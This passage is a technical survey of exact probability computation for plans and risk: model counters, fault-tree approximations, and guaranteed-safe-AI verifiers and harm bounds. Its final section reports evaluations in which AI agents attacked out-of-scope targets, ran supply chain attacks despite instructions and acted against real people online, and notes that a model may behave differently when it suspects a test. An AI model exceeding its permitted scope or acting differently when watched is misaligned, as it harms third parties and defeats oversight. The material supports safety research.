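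Holtzen and colleagues compile all the sequences of events that reach the goal into a decision diagram. For a fixed domain and a suitable variable order, the diagram's size grows at most linearly with the number of steps. But in the worst case, it grows in proportion to the number of states and exponentially with the number of random choices in each step.

No compiled form can be small for every formula, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level. Darwiche and Marquis cite this result for forms that allow a fast test of whether a clause follows from the formula. A form that gives fast probabilities also allows this test. For example, if we set the failure probabilities of A and B to zero in the three-component system, the system's failure probability also becomes zero, which proves that "a or b" follows from its failure. Unlimited translation time wouldn't help, because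 the compiled form would be too large for some formulas. Researchers continue to look for more compact forms, as in *A canonical generalization of OBDD* (2026).

### Varying the input probabilities

The diagram for the three-component system depends only on the formula, so it stays the same when the failure probabilities change. If C's failure probability falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the four nodes' values become 0.1, 0.28, 0.02 and 0.046. For a diagram with a million nodes, trying a thousand sets of input probabilities takes a few billion simple operations, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds or minutes.

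A reviewer can also calculate how sensitive the result is to every input at once. In *A Differential Approach to Inference in Bayesian Networks*, Darwiche (2000) compiles a network into a polynomial whose variables include the input probabilities, then computes all its first derivatives in time proportional to the polynomial's size. *Sensitivity analysis in decision circuits* (2012) describes the calculation as an upward pass through the compiled form to find the values, then a downward pass to find the derivatives.

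In a decision diagram, the downward pass calculates the probability of reaching each node. We reach node C with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. From there, the result is true if C fails and false otherwise, so the derivative for C is also 0.26. The derivative for B is the sum of the contributions of its two nodes, 0.1 × (1 − 0.3) + 0.9 × (0.3 − 0) = 0.34.

| Component | Failure probability | Derivative | System's failure probability if the component never failed |
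|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

The same small improvement helps most in component A, but making a component perfect helps most in C, which fails more often.

The result is linear in each input when the others stay fixed, so the derivative also shows how much an input must change to reach a target. To bring the system's failure probability down to 0.05, a reduction of 0.048, C's failure probability must fall by 0.048/0.26, to about 0.115. If several inputs change together, the derivatives are not enough, but another upward pass gives the exact answer.

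These calculations assume that A, B and C are independent. If a common cause can make them fail together, the formula needs another variable for it, and the computer has to compile the diagram again.

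## Experiments with exact solvers

Researchers measure how large a plan today's programs can evaluate exactly by running the programs on collections of test problems. The proofs don't establish this limit.

### Early planners

*An Algorithm for Probabilistic Planning* (Kushmerick, Hanks and Weld, 1995) presented the planner BURIDAN, which builds up a plan until its probability of success passes a threshold. The paper compared four algorithms for evaluating the plans. One moves forward through the plan and updates the probabilities of the possible states, as in the table for the beach. Another translates the plan into a Bayesian network.

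Majercik and Littman's *MAXPLAN* (1998) describes a planner that converts the planning problem into an instance of E-MAJSAT, then solves it with techniques from satisfiability and dynamic programming. On some standard test problems, the planner was up to ten times as fast as BURIDAN.

Domshlak and Hoffmann presented the planner Probabilistic-FF in *Probabilistic Planning via Heuristic Forward Search and Weighted Model Counting* (2007). It searches for action sequences for an agent that observes nothing, and it evaluates the sequences it tries with a weighted model counter. They reported an improvement of several orders of magnitude over earlier planners.

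### Turning a plan into a weighted count

In weighted model counting, each variable has one weight for true and one for false. The weight of an assignment is the product of its variables' weights, and the program adds up the weights of all satisfying assignments.

Take the two-step plan dig, erect. Three variables represent the chance events:

- r₁: the dig works (probability 1/2).
- r₂: the attempt at the castle would work with a moat (1/2).
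- r₃: the attempt would work without a moat (1/4).

Each has a weight for true equal to its probability and a weight for false equal to one minus that probability. The variable m means there is a moat after the first step, and c means there is a castle after the second. Chance doesn't set m or c directly, so each has weight 1 whether it is true or false.

The clauses describe the domain's rules. Two of them make m true exactly when the dig works:

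(not m or r₁), (m or not r₁).

Four more make c follow r₂ if there is a moat and r₃ if there isn't:

(not m or not c or r₂), (not m or c or not r₂), (m or not c or r₃), (m or c or not r₃).

The last clause, (c), requires the plan to reach its goal. Four of the 32 assignments satisfy the whole formula, and c is true in all of them:

| r₁ | r₂ | r₃ | m | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/16 |
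| true | true | false | true | 1/2 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/16 |
| false | true | true | false | 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/16 |
| false | false | true | false | 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/16 |

The weights add up to 6/16, or 3/8. This is the plan's success probability, since a dig followed by an attempt gives 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4. Each additional step needs a new copy of the variables and rules, so the formula's length grows in proportion to the number of steps. To compute the probability of failure, we replace the last clause with (not c), and the count becomes 5/8.

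A counter can start by fixing m instead of listing the assignments. If m is true, r₁ and r₂ must also be true and r₃ is free, which gives 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/4. If m is false, r₁ must be false, r₃ must be true and r₂ is free, which gives 1/2 × 1 × 1/4 = 1/8. In larger formulas, fixing a few variables often splits the rest into parts that share no variables. The counter handles each part separately and multiplies the results. It also stores each part's result in case the same part comes up again, which is called component caching.

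### The weighted track of the Model Counting Competition

Counters have competed every year since 2020. Fichte and Hecher (2025), in *The Model Counting Competitions 2021–2023*, report the results of three of these contests. Each counter had one hour and 32 gigabytes of memory per formula, and the organisers ranked the counters on 100 formulas per track that they had kept secret. The weighted track is the closest to plan evaluation. The table shows how many of its formulas the main counters solved:

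| Counter | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SharpSAT-TD | 90 | 75 | 75 |
| D4 | 80 | 66 | 67 |
| GPMC | – | 68 | 62 |
| c2d | 79 | 60 | – |
| ExactMC with the preprocessor Arjun | – | – | 59 |
| DPMC | 46 | 43 | 25 |

The formulas changed every year, so the fall from 90 to 75 doesn't mean that SharpSAT-TD got worse.

SharpSAT-TD uses component caching, and a tree decomposition (a structure closely related to treewidth) helps it choose which variable to fix next. D4 and c2d compile the formula into a form like those in the previous section. DPMC uses dynamic programming over a tree decomposition. It solved only a third as many formulas as SharpSAT-TD in 2023, which suggests that the best counters benefit from more than low treewidth.

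Exact counters also did well against approximate ones. In the 2023 track for unweighted counting, SharpSAT-TD solved 82 formulas, three more than a combination of programs that could fall back on the approximate counter ApproxMC. *Model Counting* (Marquis, Hashimoto and Fichte, 2026), a report on a research meeting in Japan, states that component caching and compilation now often outperform approximate techniques, though approximation can still give rough figures for very large formulas.

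The organisers' archive for the *Model Counting Competition 2024* (2024) lists the same four tracks as in 2023 and a bonus track for weighted counting.

### Ganak2

*Engineering an Efficient Probabilistic Exact Model Counter* (Soos and Meel, 2025) reports a later test of the counter Ganak2 on a larger collection of 1,600 formulas from past competitions. Ganak2 solved 1,121 of them (70%) within an hour each, while the best earlier counter solved 1,032 (64.5%).

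According to the software archive for *Engineering an Efficient Probabilistic Exact Model Counter*, the 1,600 formulas in the test come from the 2023 and 2024 competitions, with 200 from each of four tracks per year. Two of those tracks use weights. The test compared Ganak2 with D4, GPMC and SharpSAT-TD, which each had 45 gigabytes of memory, while Ganak2 needed only 9. Simplification reduced the median number of variables per formula from 2,297 to 410 before the main search began. Repeating all the runs would take about three weeks on a machine with 22 processor cores and a terabyte of memory.

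The word "probabilistic" in the title refers to the way Ganak stores its results. To save memory, Ganak identifies each part of a formula by a short code. If two different parts had the same code, the program would reuse the wrong count. Its answers are therefore exact only with high probability.

### Specialised programs

Two preprints from May 2026 compare Ganak with programs built for particular kinds of problem. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) presents XCount, which measures how sensitive the output of a set of decision trees is to changes in the input. XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 instances, and Ganak solved 721. The time limit was at most about 31 minutes, judging by the two programs' penalised average times, which normally count each unsolved instance as twice the limit. XCount's counts are approximate, but most were very close to the exact value on instances that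 Ganak also solved. XCount had more difficulty with larger instances, and solved fewer than half of those with more than 400 guards (the conditions that the trees test).

*Solving Combinatorial Counting Problems with Weighted First-Order Model Counting* (2026) uses a first-order method that can treat interchangeable objects as a group instead of giving each one its own variables. The method solved 271 of 272 real-world counting problems. Translating the problems into ordinary formulas and running the solver Ganak on them solved 269, gave two wrong answers and ran out of time once. The first-order method was also faster, by a margin that grew with the size of the translated formula. The same idea might help with plans that involve many identical components.

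### Rubicon and Storm

Model checkers are another kind of exact solver. Storm, a leading one for probabilistic models, computes the probability of reaching a goal within h steps by updating the states' probabilities h times. Rubicon, a program by Holtzen and colleagues, translates the same models into programs for Dice, a probabilistic inference tool that builds the decision diagrams described earlier and computes weighted counts from them. In their 2021 experiments, Rubicon scaled better than existing model checkers on selected benchmarks.

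Their example of factories whose workers go on strike shows why. Storm can list the states one by one or store the transition table as a decision diagram with a number at the end of each path. The diagram is compact only if many of its numbers are equal. When all twenty factories have the same strike probabilities, the joint transition table has at most 1,771 different values. When each factory has its own strike probabilities, the table can have more than a million different values, and few parts of the diagram can merge. Rubicon's diagram doesn't contain the probabilities, so its size doesn't depend on how many of them are equal.

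Storm does better when the model has few reachable states but many random choices per step. It can reuse the same table for every step, while Rubicon's diagram has to represent each step's chance events separately, which can make it very large. A reviewer would therefore start with Storm for a small flat domain with a long plan, and with Rubicon for a domain with many loosely connected components that all have different failure rates.

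### How the organisers choose test formulas

A counter that solves 75 of 100 competition formulas won't necessarily solve three quarters of the formulas that reviewers produce, because the share of difficult formulas in the competition was partly the organisers' choice. For 2022 and 2023, Fichte and Hecher first removed formulas that had no satisfying assignments or that an older counter could solve within a minute. From the rest, they drew 160 formulas per track that existing counters had solved and 40 that those counters hadn't. For the first contest, Fichte, Hecher and Hamiti (2020), in *The Model Counting Competition 2020*, similarly ran five counters for up to two hours on each unweighted formula to sort the collection by difficulty, and then took most of their selection from the harder categories.

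Few of the formulas come from planning. The new sets for 2023 contained 643 formulas about bit-vector counters, 191 about the reliability of real power grids, 56 about robotic planning and 6 about paths through a grid. All were submitted for unweighted counting. The power grid formulas may resemble a safety reviewer's problem more than the robotic planning formulas do, because planning formulas are often used to count possible plans instead of the outcomes of one plan.

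The weights in the weighted track are mostly artificial. In 2021, 2022 and 2023, nobody submitted new weighted formulas, so the organisers used two programs to add weights to existing formulas. One chose the weights at random, and the other compiled the formula and then chose weights to fit the compiled form. These weights may behave differently from the failure probabilities of a real plant, many of which are close to zero.

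The number of variables is a poor predictor of how hard a formula is. The next table compares the formulas in the unweighted track that at least one counter solved with those that none solved. The 2023 figures exclude five solved formulas for which the organisers had no treewidth bound.

| Year and result | Formulas | Median variables | Median clauses | Median upper bound on treewidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
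| 2021, solved | 90 | 1,494 | 5,396 | 56 |
| 2021, unsolved | 10 | 3,231 | 76,694 | 435 |
| 2022, solved | 83 | 759 | 3,174 | 76 |
| 2022, unsolved | 17 | 729 | 10,543 | 195 |
| 2023, solved | 85 | 3,754 | 18,764 | 67 |
| 2023, unsolved | 10 | 3,834 | 26,873 | 172 |

In 2022, the solved formulas had a slightly higher median number of variables than the unsolved ones, and one solved formula had 349,990. The five formulas missing from the table had a median of 137,358 variables.

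The unsolved formulas have much higher bounds on their treewidth. Fichte and Hecher warn against reading this as a correlation, because a heuristic program computed the bounds and the true treewidth may be lower. Counters also solve formulas with high bounds. The median bound for formulas solved in 2023 was 67, and with a treewidth of 67, variable elimination could need about 3 × 10^20 combinations for a single variable. Fichte and Hecher also found no link between difficulty and how strongly the variables form clusters. They leave open which features of a formula predict a counter's performance.

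In practice, a reviewer has to try an exact counter to see whether it works, and trying more than one helps. In 2023, 90 of the 100 unweighted formulas were solved by at least one counter, while the best single counter solved 82.

Most exact counters output nothing until they finish, so if every counter runs out of time, the reviewer usually gets no figure. A simulation that stops early still provides an estimate, with a wider margin of error. Running out of time isn't evidence that the plan is risky. A different encoding or two more hours of computation might be enough to evaluate the same plan.

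### Wrong answers and rounding

A wrong count is hard to notice because the output is a single number. Counts in the competition are typically around 10^16, which is too large to check by listing assignments.

Marquis and colleagues write that bugs are still quite common in counters. Some arise when counters combine two techniques that are each correct on their own. Counters add clauses during the search to avoid repeating mistakes, and they store the counts of separate parts of the formula. If an added clause affects the count of one part in a way that depends on the rest of the formula, the stored count can be wrong when the counter reuses it. A speaker at the meeting called this "cache poisoning".

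Even the winner of the 2021 weighted track, SharpSAT-TD, gave one wrong answer. The program narasimha, which combined exact counters with ApproxMC, gave 37 answers outside the permitted error of 1% and 25 within it. Since 2022, the organisers have ranked counters separately according to their claimed precision. A single wrong answer removes a counter from the strictest ranking. The next ranking allows errors of up to 0.1%, plus up to 20 answers with larger errors, so a high place in it doesn't guarantee that every answer is right.

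The organisers computed the expected counts in advance with the best counters from the previous year. Where those counters had failed, the organisers had no independent answer and treated any count that a competitor produced as a solution.

Rounding can also make a risk figure wrong. Ordinary floating-point numbers have about 16 significant digits, so if a plan fails with probability 10^-20, its computed success probability rounds to 1, and subtracting that from 1 gives a failure probability of zero. The reviewer can avoid this by counting the failures directly, using the clause (not c) in place of (c), or by choosing a counter with unlimited precision. The competition also requires counters to report the logarithm of each result, so that very small weighted counts don't look like zero.

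### Checking the count

Developers look for bugs by fuzzing, which means running a counter on many automatically generated formulas and looking for wrong results. Ganak2 was tested this way. Fuzzing can make errors rarer, but it doesn't show that a particular count is right.

A certificate can show that a counter's result is correct. The counter outputs the compiled form of the formula, and another program adds a proof that this form is equivalent to the original. An independent checker then verifies the proof and recomputes the count. The checker has to be correct too. Fichte and Szeider (2026), in *count-catcher*, found that a widely used format's fast, unverified checker reported a wrong count for 7 of 91 certificates. Changing one line of its source code fixed the problem. The format's verified checker relied on two unproved lemmas, and Fichte and Szeider removed that dependence.

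Their own tool, count-catcher, turns a certificate into a theorem in the proof assistant Lean. They obtained theorems for 96 of 180 formulas from the 2022 competition, with certificates of up to 33.9 gigabytes. The three main checks took about a quarter of the time the older verified checker took. The theorems' correctness still depends on Lean's software, including its compiler.

Count-catcher proves unweighted counts, but it could still be used for a plan's success probability if the weighted chance events were replaced with fair coin flips, as in the earlier beach example.

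The user also has to prove that the formula describes the right problem. Suppose the modeller of the plan (dig, erect) forgets the clause (m or not c or r₃). The castle can then appear without a moat even when the attempt fails, and the weighted count rises from 3/8 to 3/4. Every correct counter would return 3/4, and a certificate would confirm it, because 3/4 is the correct count for the formula without that clause.

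## How engineers and AI safety researchers obtain risk figures

Nuclear engineers have for decades estimated the chances of rare accidents with a method called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) or probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), which combines fault trees with event trees. Their models are Boolean formulas like the ones that exact counters accept, but the engineers mostly rely on approximations.

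### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree shows how component failures, called basic events, combine to make a system fail. "And" and "or" gates connect these events to the top event, which is the failure of the whole system. A fault tree need not be a tree in the mathematical sense, because the same event may feed several gates (*Fuzzy Fault Trees*, 2025).

Take a cooling system with a main line and a backup line. The main line fails if valve V sticks. The backup fails if pump P or controller Q fails. Cooling fails if both lines do:

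V and (P or Q).

A cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if no smaller part of it would be enough. Here the minimal cut sets are {V, P} and {V, Q}. Standard fault trees contain no negations, so a failed system stays failed if more components fail, as *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) points out. The top event therefore occurs exactly when all the events in at least one minimal cut set occur.

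An event tree begins with an initiating event, such as a pipe break, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works or fails. Each system has its own fault tree. A path through the event tree is called a sequence. If a pipe breaks once in a hundred years on average and cooling then fails with probability 0.028, the sequence "break, no cooling" has a frequency of 0.00028 per year, or about once in 3,600 years.

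### Why the exact top-event probability is #P-hard

A computer can work up a fault tree gate by gate and find the exact probability of the top event in linear time if the basic events are independent and each feeds only one gate. The problem is #P-hard when events can feed more than one gate.

One example is the earlier plant whose components each have an even chance of surviving a storm. If all the components that can perform a given safety function fail, the plant can't start, so those components form a cut set. Counting the satisfying assignments of the corresponding formula is #P-complete even when every clause has two literals. The exact probability is therefore hard to compute even if the engineers already have a complete list of minimal cut sets, each with only two components.

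Real components fail much less than half the time, but this alone doesn't make the exact top-event probability easy to compute. Suppose each of n components has odds of failure of 1 to 2^(n+1). If we divide the exact top-event probability by the probability that nothing fails, separate blocks of the result's binary digits give the number of ways the system can fail with one failed component, with two, and so on. The sum of these numbers is the answer to the counting problem. Small failure probabilities do make approximations much more accurate.

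### Two standard approximations

The rare-event approximation adds up the probabilities of the minimal cut sets. The minimal-cut upper bound combines them as if they were independent. If V, P and Q fail independently with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the cooling system gives:

- Exact value: 0.1 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.028.
- Rare-event sum: 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.03.
- Minimal-cut upper bound: 1 − (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.02) = 0.0298.

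The rare-event sum double-counts the case where all three components fail, which has probability 0.002. The minimal-cut upper bound subtracts only 0.0002 for this case because it doesn't account for V being in both cut sets.

| Failure probabilities of V, P and Q | Exact | Minimal-cut upper bound | Rare-event sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001, 0.001, 0.002 | 0.000002998 | 0.000003 (rounded) | 0.000003 |
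| 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.028 | 0.0298 | 0.03 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.4375 | 0.5 |

With reliable components, both approximations are less than 0.1% too high. In the last row, which might describe a plant after an earthquake, the rare-event sum is a third too high.

*Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) also attributes the gap to events that the minimal cut sets share, and describes a version of the upper bound that treats these events separately. Taking V out of both cut sets gives the exact value, 0.1 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8). This works because V is in every cut set, but a large fault tree may have no such event.

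### Epstein and Rauzy's comparison with exact results

For a long time, nobody could check these approximations on a large plant model because nobody had the exact answer. Epstein and Rauzy (2005), in *Can we trust PRA?*, obtained exact answers for one model from the nuclear industry by ordering the variables and rewriting the formulas in ways that kept the decision diagrams small enough to evaluate all 181 sequences. The standard method gave wrong results for a significant proportion of the sequences. It also misranked components by importance, though to a lesser extent. Epstein and Rauzy warned against drawing definitive conclusions from a single model.

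*Can We Trust PSA?* describes three sources of error. One is summing the cut sets' probabilities, which is inaccurate when events are fairly likely or there are many cut sets. Suppose a system fails if at least three of its six components fail, each with probability 0.1. It has twenty minimal cut sets with probability 0.001 each, so the rare-event sum is 0.02, but the exact probability is 0.01585. A decision diagram with twelve nodes would give the exact value.

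Truncation can cause much larger errors. A big model may have too many minimal cut sets to list, so the software discards those below a chosen probability. In Epstein and Rauzy's example, an analyst keeps a thousand cut sets with a probability of 10^-9 each and drops a million with a probability of 10^-11 each. The kept sets total 10^-6 and the dropped sets total 10^-5, so the reported figure is about a tenth of the full sum. Epstein and Rauzy write that most practitioners largely ignore this problem.

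The third source of error is the treatment of systems that work. Suppose one safety system fails if valve V or pump X fails, another fails if V or pump Y fails, and each component fails with probability 0.1. For the first system to work and the second to fail, V and X must work and Y must fail, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. Minimal cut sets contain only failures, so a common method starts with the second system's cut sets, {V} and {Y}, and removes {V} because it would also have stopped the first system. That leaves {Y}, with probability 0.1. If an earthquake raises every failure probability to 1/2, the exact value is 0.125, but the method gives 0.5.

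Truncation makes the figure too low, while the other two errors usually make it too high, so an analyst who has made all three can't tell whether the result is above or below the true value. The software could get an upper bound by adding the probabilities of all the partial combinations it discarded back to the result, but with millions of discarded combinations the bound might be too high to be useful.

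### How practice has responded

Truncation was established long before Epstein and Rauzy's paper. Modarres and Dezfuli (1984), in *A Truncation Methodology for Evaluating Large Fault Trees*, described leaving out some minimal cut sets as the usual practice for nuclear fault trees, which could have more than a thousand basic events. Practitioners have generally argued that the approximations are good enough when all events are rare, but earthquake studies have added many likely events to their models. Some commercial programs can now remove the summation error, though not the truncation error, by building a decision diagram from the list of minimal cut sets. For a fault tree without negations, the result is a lower bound on the top-event probability, because the diagram leaves out the discarded cut sets.

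Exact evaluation of whole plant models has remained a research topic. Nusbaumer (2007) studied it with decision diagrams for nuclear plants in *Analytical Solutions of Linked Fault Tree Probabilistic Risk Assessments*. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Official Transcript of Proceedings*, one of its advisory committees heard presentations from Epstein and from the industry's research institute on new software. Still, according to *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, constructing all the minimal cut sets or the full decision diagram is impossible in the most important cases. Yan and Andrews also report that a good variable order can be hard to find and that in extreme cases the diagram cannot be built. Their solution is again to truncate the cut sets.

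With a complete list of cut sets, Karp and Luby's sampling method could estimate the top-event probability to within 1%. If the list is truncated, the method accurately estimates the probability for the listed cut sets but provides no information about the missing ones.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some AI safety researchers want AI systems to come with quantitative safety guarantees, as nuclear plants and aircraft do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes systems with three components. A world model describes the effects of the AI's actions, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the AI meets the specification in the world model. If the world model is probabilistic, the verifier's task is a form of plan evaluation.

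The guarantee in the proposal can be a proof that the AI never violates the specification or a sound upper bound on the probability that it does. If neither is available, it can be an estimate of such a bound that converges to the right value as the computer gets more time. The proposal therefore doesn't call for an exact probability. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to check. Methods that only converge eventually are at level 6, and a sound upper bound is at level 9. They say that strong guarantees require at least level 8, where one can also tell at any given time how much the verifier has left unchecked.

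An upper bound on the probability of harm is easier to provide than the exact value, since 1 is always a valid bound, but a useful bound can still be hard to compute. The obstacle is the same as for estimates with a guaranteed relative error. If a fast verifier always gave a bound of at most twice the true probability, for every succinct world model, it could also be used to decide satisfiability. Unless P equals NP, any fast verifier must therefore exceed that limit for some models.

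Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that exact Bayesian learning of a world model is usually intractable and that models verified against the laws of physics would have "immense computational complexity". Guaranteeing even simple properties of software currently takes a lot of specialised work, much of which they hope AI systems will automate. They also suggest approving an AI system only for a limited period, because a shorter horizon makes verification easier. In discussing verifiers, they give no running times or complexity class for computing the bound.

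One of their suggestions could make the computation harder. They propose a world model that lists possible human behaviours without assigning probabilities, because people are difficult to predict. The verifier has to show that the AI is safe under each behaviour. In a succinct domain, deciding whether some short behaviour raises the probability of harm above a threshold is NP^PP-complete, because it is the plan existence problem with the human as the planner.

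The guarantee also depends on the world model being right. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.001 and a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37%.

Engineers and AI safety researchers use fault trees to show how redundancy can reduce risk. If two independent safeguards each fail at most once in n cases, both fail together at most once in n² cases. For example, if two independent monitors each miss 1% of harmful actions, one in 10,000 harmful actions would get past both. But if a tenth of each monitor's misses come from a shared blind spot, about 11 in 10,000 get past both.

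### A bound based on cautious theories

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues address the case where nobody knows which world model is right. Their system assigns a probability to each of many candidate models and updates these probabilities as data comes in. Before the AI acts, the system finds the highest probability of harm that any still-plausible model predicts, and rejects the action if this exceeds a threshold.

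To decide which theories are plausible, it ranks them from most to least probable. A theory stays in the set if its probability is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and all the theories above it. Suppose there are four theories, which all started with probability 1/4:

| Theory | Current probability | Fraction of the total so far | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.001 |
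| 2 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.9 |

With α = 0.05, the first three theories stay in the set, so the bound is 0.3. The average prediction, weighted by the theories' probabilities, is 0.0486. At C = 0.1, a system using the average would allow the action, while the cautious system would reject it.

If the true theory is among those considered and had prior probability p, the bound is proven to hold at all times with probability at least 1 − α/p, which is 80% in the example. Lowering α to 0.01 raises this minimum probability to 96%, but theory 4 then joins the set and the bound rises to 0.9.

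When there are many theories, each starts with a low probability, so α must be tiny. Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a game in which an agent chooses among ten actions with unknown rewards, and too high a reward causes an explosion and ends the game. There were 1,024 possible reward rules, all equally likely at first, so 95% confidence would require α to be below about 0.00005. In 10,000 games per setting, a low α made the system reject almost every action, while an α close to 1 led to frequent explosions. At values in between, the method performed about as well as using the average prediction.

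The threshold applies to each action separately, so the risk adds up. According to the paper, 25 actions with a 0.1 probability of harm each would together have a 0.93 probability of causing harm. Setting the limit for each action at 0.0004 would keep the total below 0.01.

Bengio and colleagues list as open problems how to estimate the theories' probabilities efficiently and how to search for a cautious theory before each action the AI takes. They write that finding the whole set of plausible theories is much harder than estimating the probabilities. They suggest training neural networks to do both jobs quickly, but warn that such networks make errors and that the AI might learn to exploit them. The proven bound becomes an estimate if a network supplies the figures.

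Some AI safety researchers expect that checking one answer will be easier than checking a system for every possible input. This is plausible, but if a theory describes the world by variables and rules, computing the probability of harm it predicts for even a single action can be #P-hard.

### The proposals in 2025 and 2026

Yoshua Bengio now leads research at LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing an AI system called Scientist AI. When LawZero launched in June 2025, Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reported that the system would estimate how likely an AI agent's actions are to cause harm and block those that are too risky. LawZero has since published a safety case for the system's predictor, which it says is trained only to estimate the probabilities of events.

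Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would assess and reduce the risks of other AI systems. ARIA wanted quantitative guarantees like those people expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation. But the usual risk figure for a nuclear plant is calculated from a truncated list of cut sets (combinations of failures that would cause an accident), so it is neither exact nor a proven upper bound.

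ARIA had set aside £18 million to develop the machine learning for this, but later cancelled that part of the programme. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it revised its plans in May 2026 to concentrate on software tools and cybersecurity. It still wants quantitative guarantees, but for AI-generated code, control systems and models in fields such as secure software and energy grid balancing. Engineers can describe these much more completely than the world in which a general-purpose AI acts.

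### Frequencies from test runs

Published evaluations of AI agents mostly report how often an outcome occurred in a set of test runs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published one of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on 28 September 2026, according to AISI's list of posts. In simulations, the model completed an attack on targets outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. These percentages appear in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), which doesn't give the number of runs.

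The precision of a measured attack rate depends on the number of runs. A rate of 29.2% could come from 7 attacks in 24 runs or 292 in 1,000. With 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality limits the error to 28 percentage points for 24 runs and about 4 for 1,000. At the same confidence level, zero attacks in 24 runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to 12%.

In a December 2026 evaluation, AISI asked models to take control of a simulated company network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. Twelve successes in 12 runs show, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate in this test is above 78%.

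Running an AI agent costs far more than simulating a plan in a simple model. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, the 18,445 runs that guarantee an estimate of the success probability within 0.01 of the true value, with 95% confidence, would cost about $3.1 million. AISI has released a tool that saves runs by stopping when an estimate is precise or stable enough. The tool resembles the sequential tests used in statistical model checking, whose error limits account for the repeated checks.

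More runs reduce only the sampling error. In the September evaluation, OpenAI's safeguards against such attacks were switched off, and AISI said the main limitation was that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. The result also depended on the instructions, since GPT-6 Astra completed attacks only occasionally after AISI stated the permitted scope more clearly. In the December test, an error in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Each percentage therefore estimates a probability within one test setup, just as a fault tree gives a probability within one model.

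A frequency is harder to interpret when it combines runs from different models. In July 2026, AISI discovered that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. It found such actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, but the runs involved several models, so 8% isn't an estimate of any one model's rate.

Researchers can measure rarer behaviour by testing a model on more tasks. The security company Socket cites a simulation in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* in which GPT-6 Astra received 34 serious flags over 54,218 tasks, or about one per 1,600. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

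Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car with exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure. As in the earlier calculation for simulated plans, 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million requires about three million miles without a failure. For an AI agent, three million runs at $168 each would cost about $500 million.
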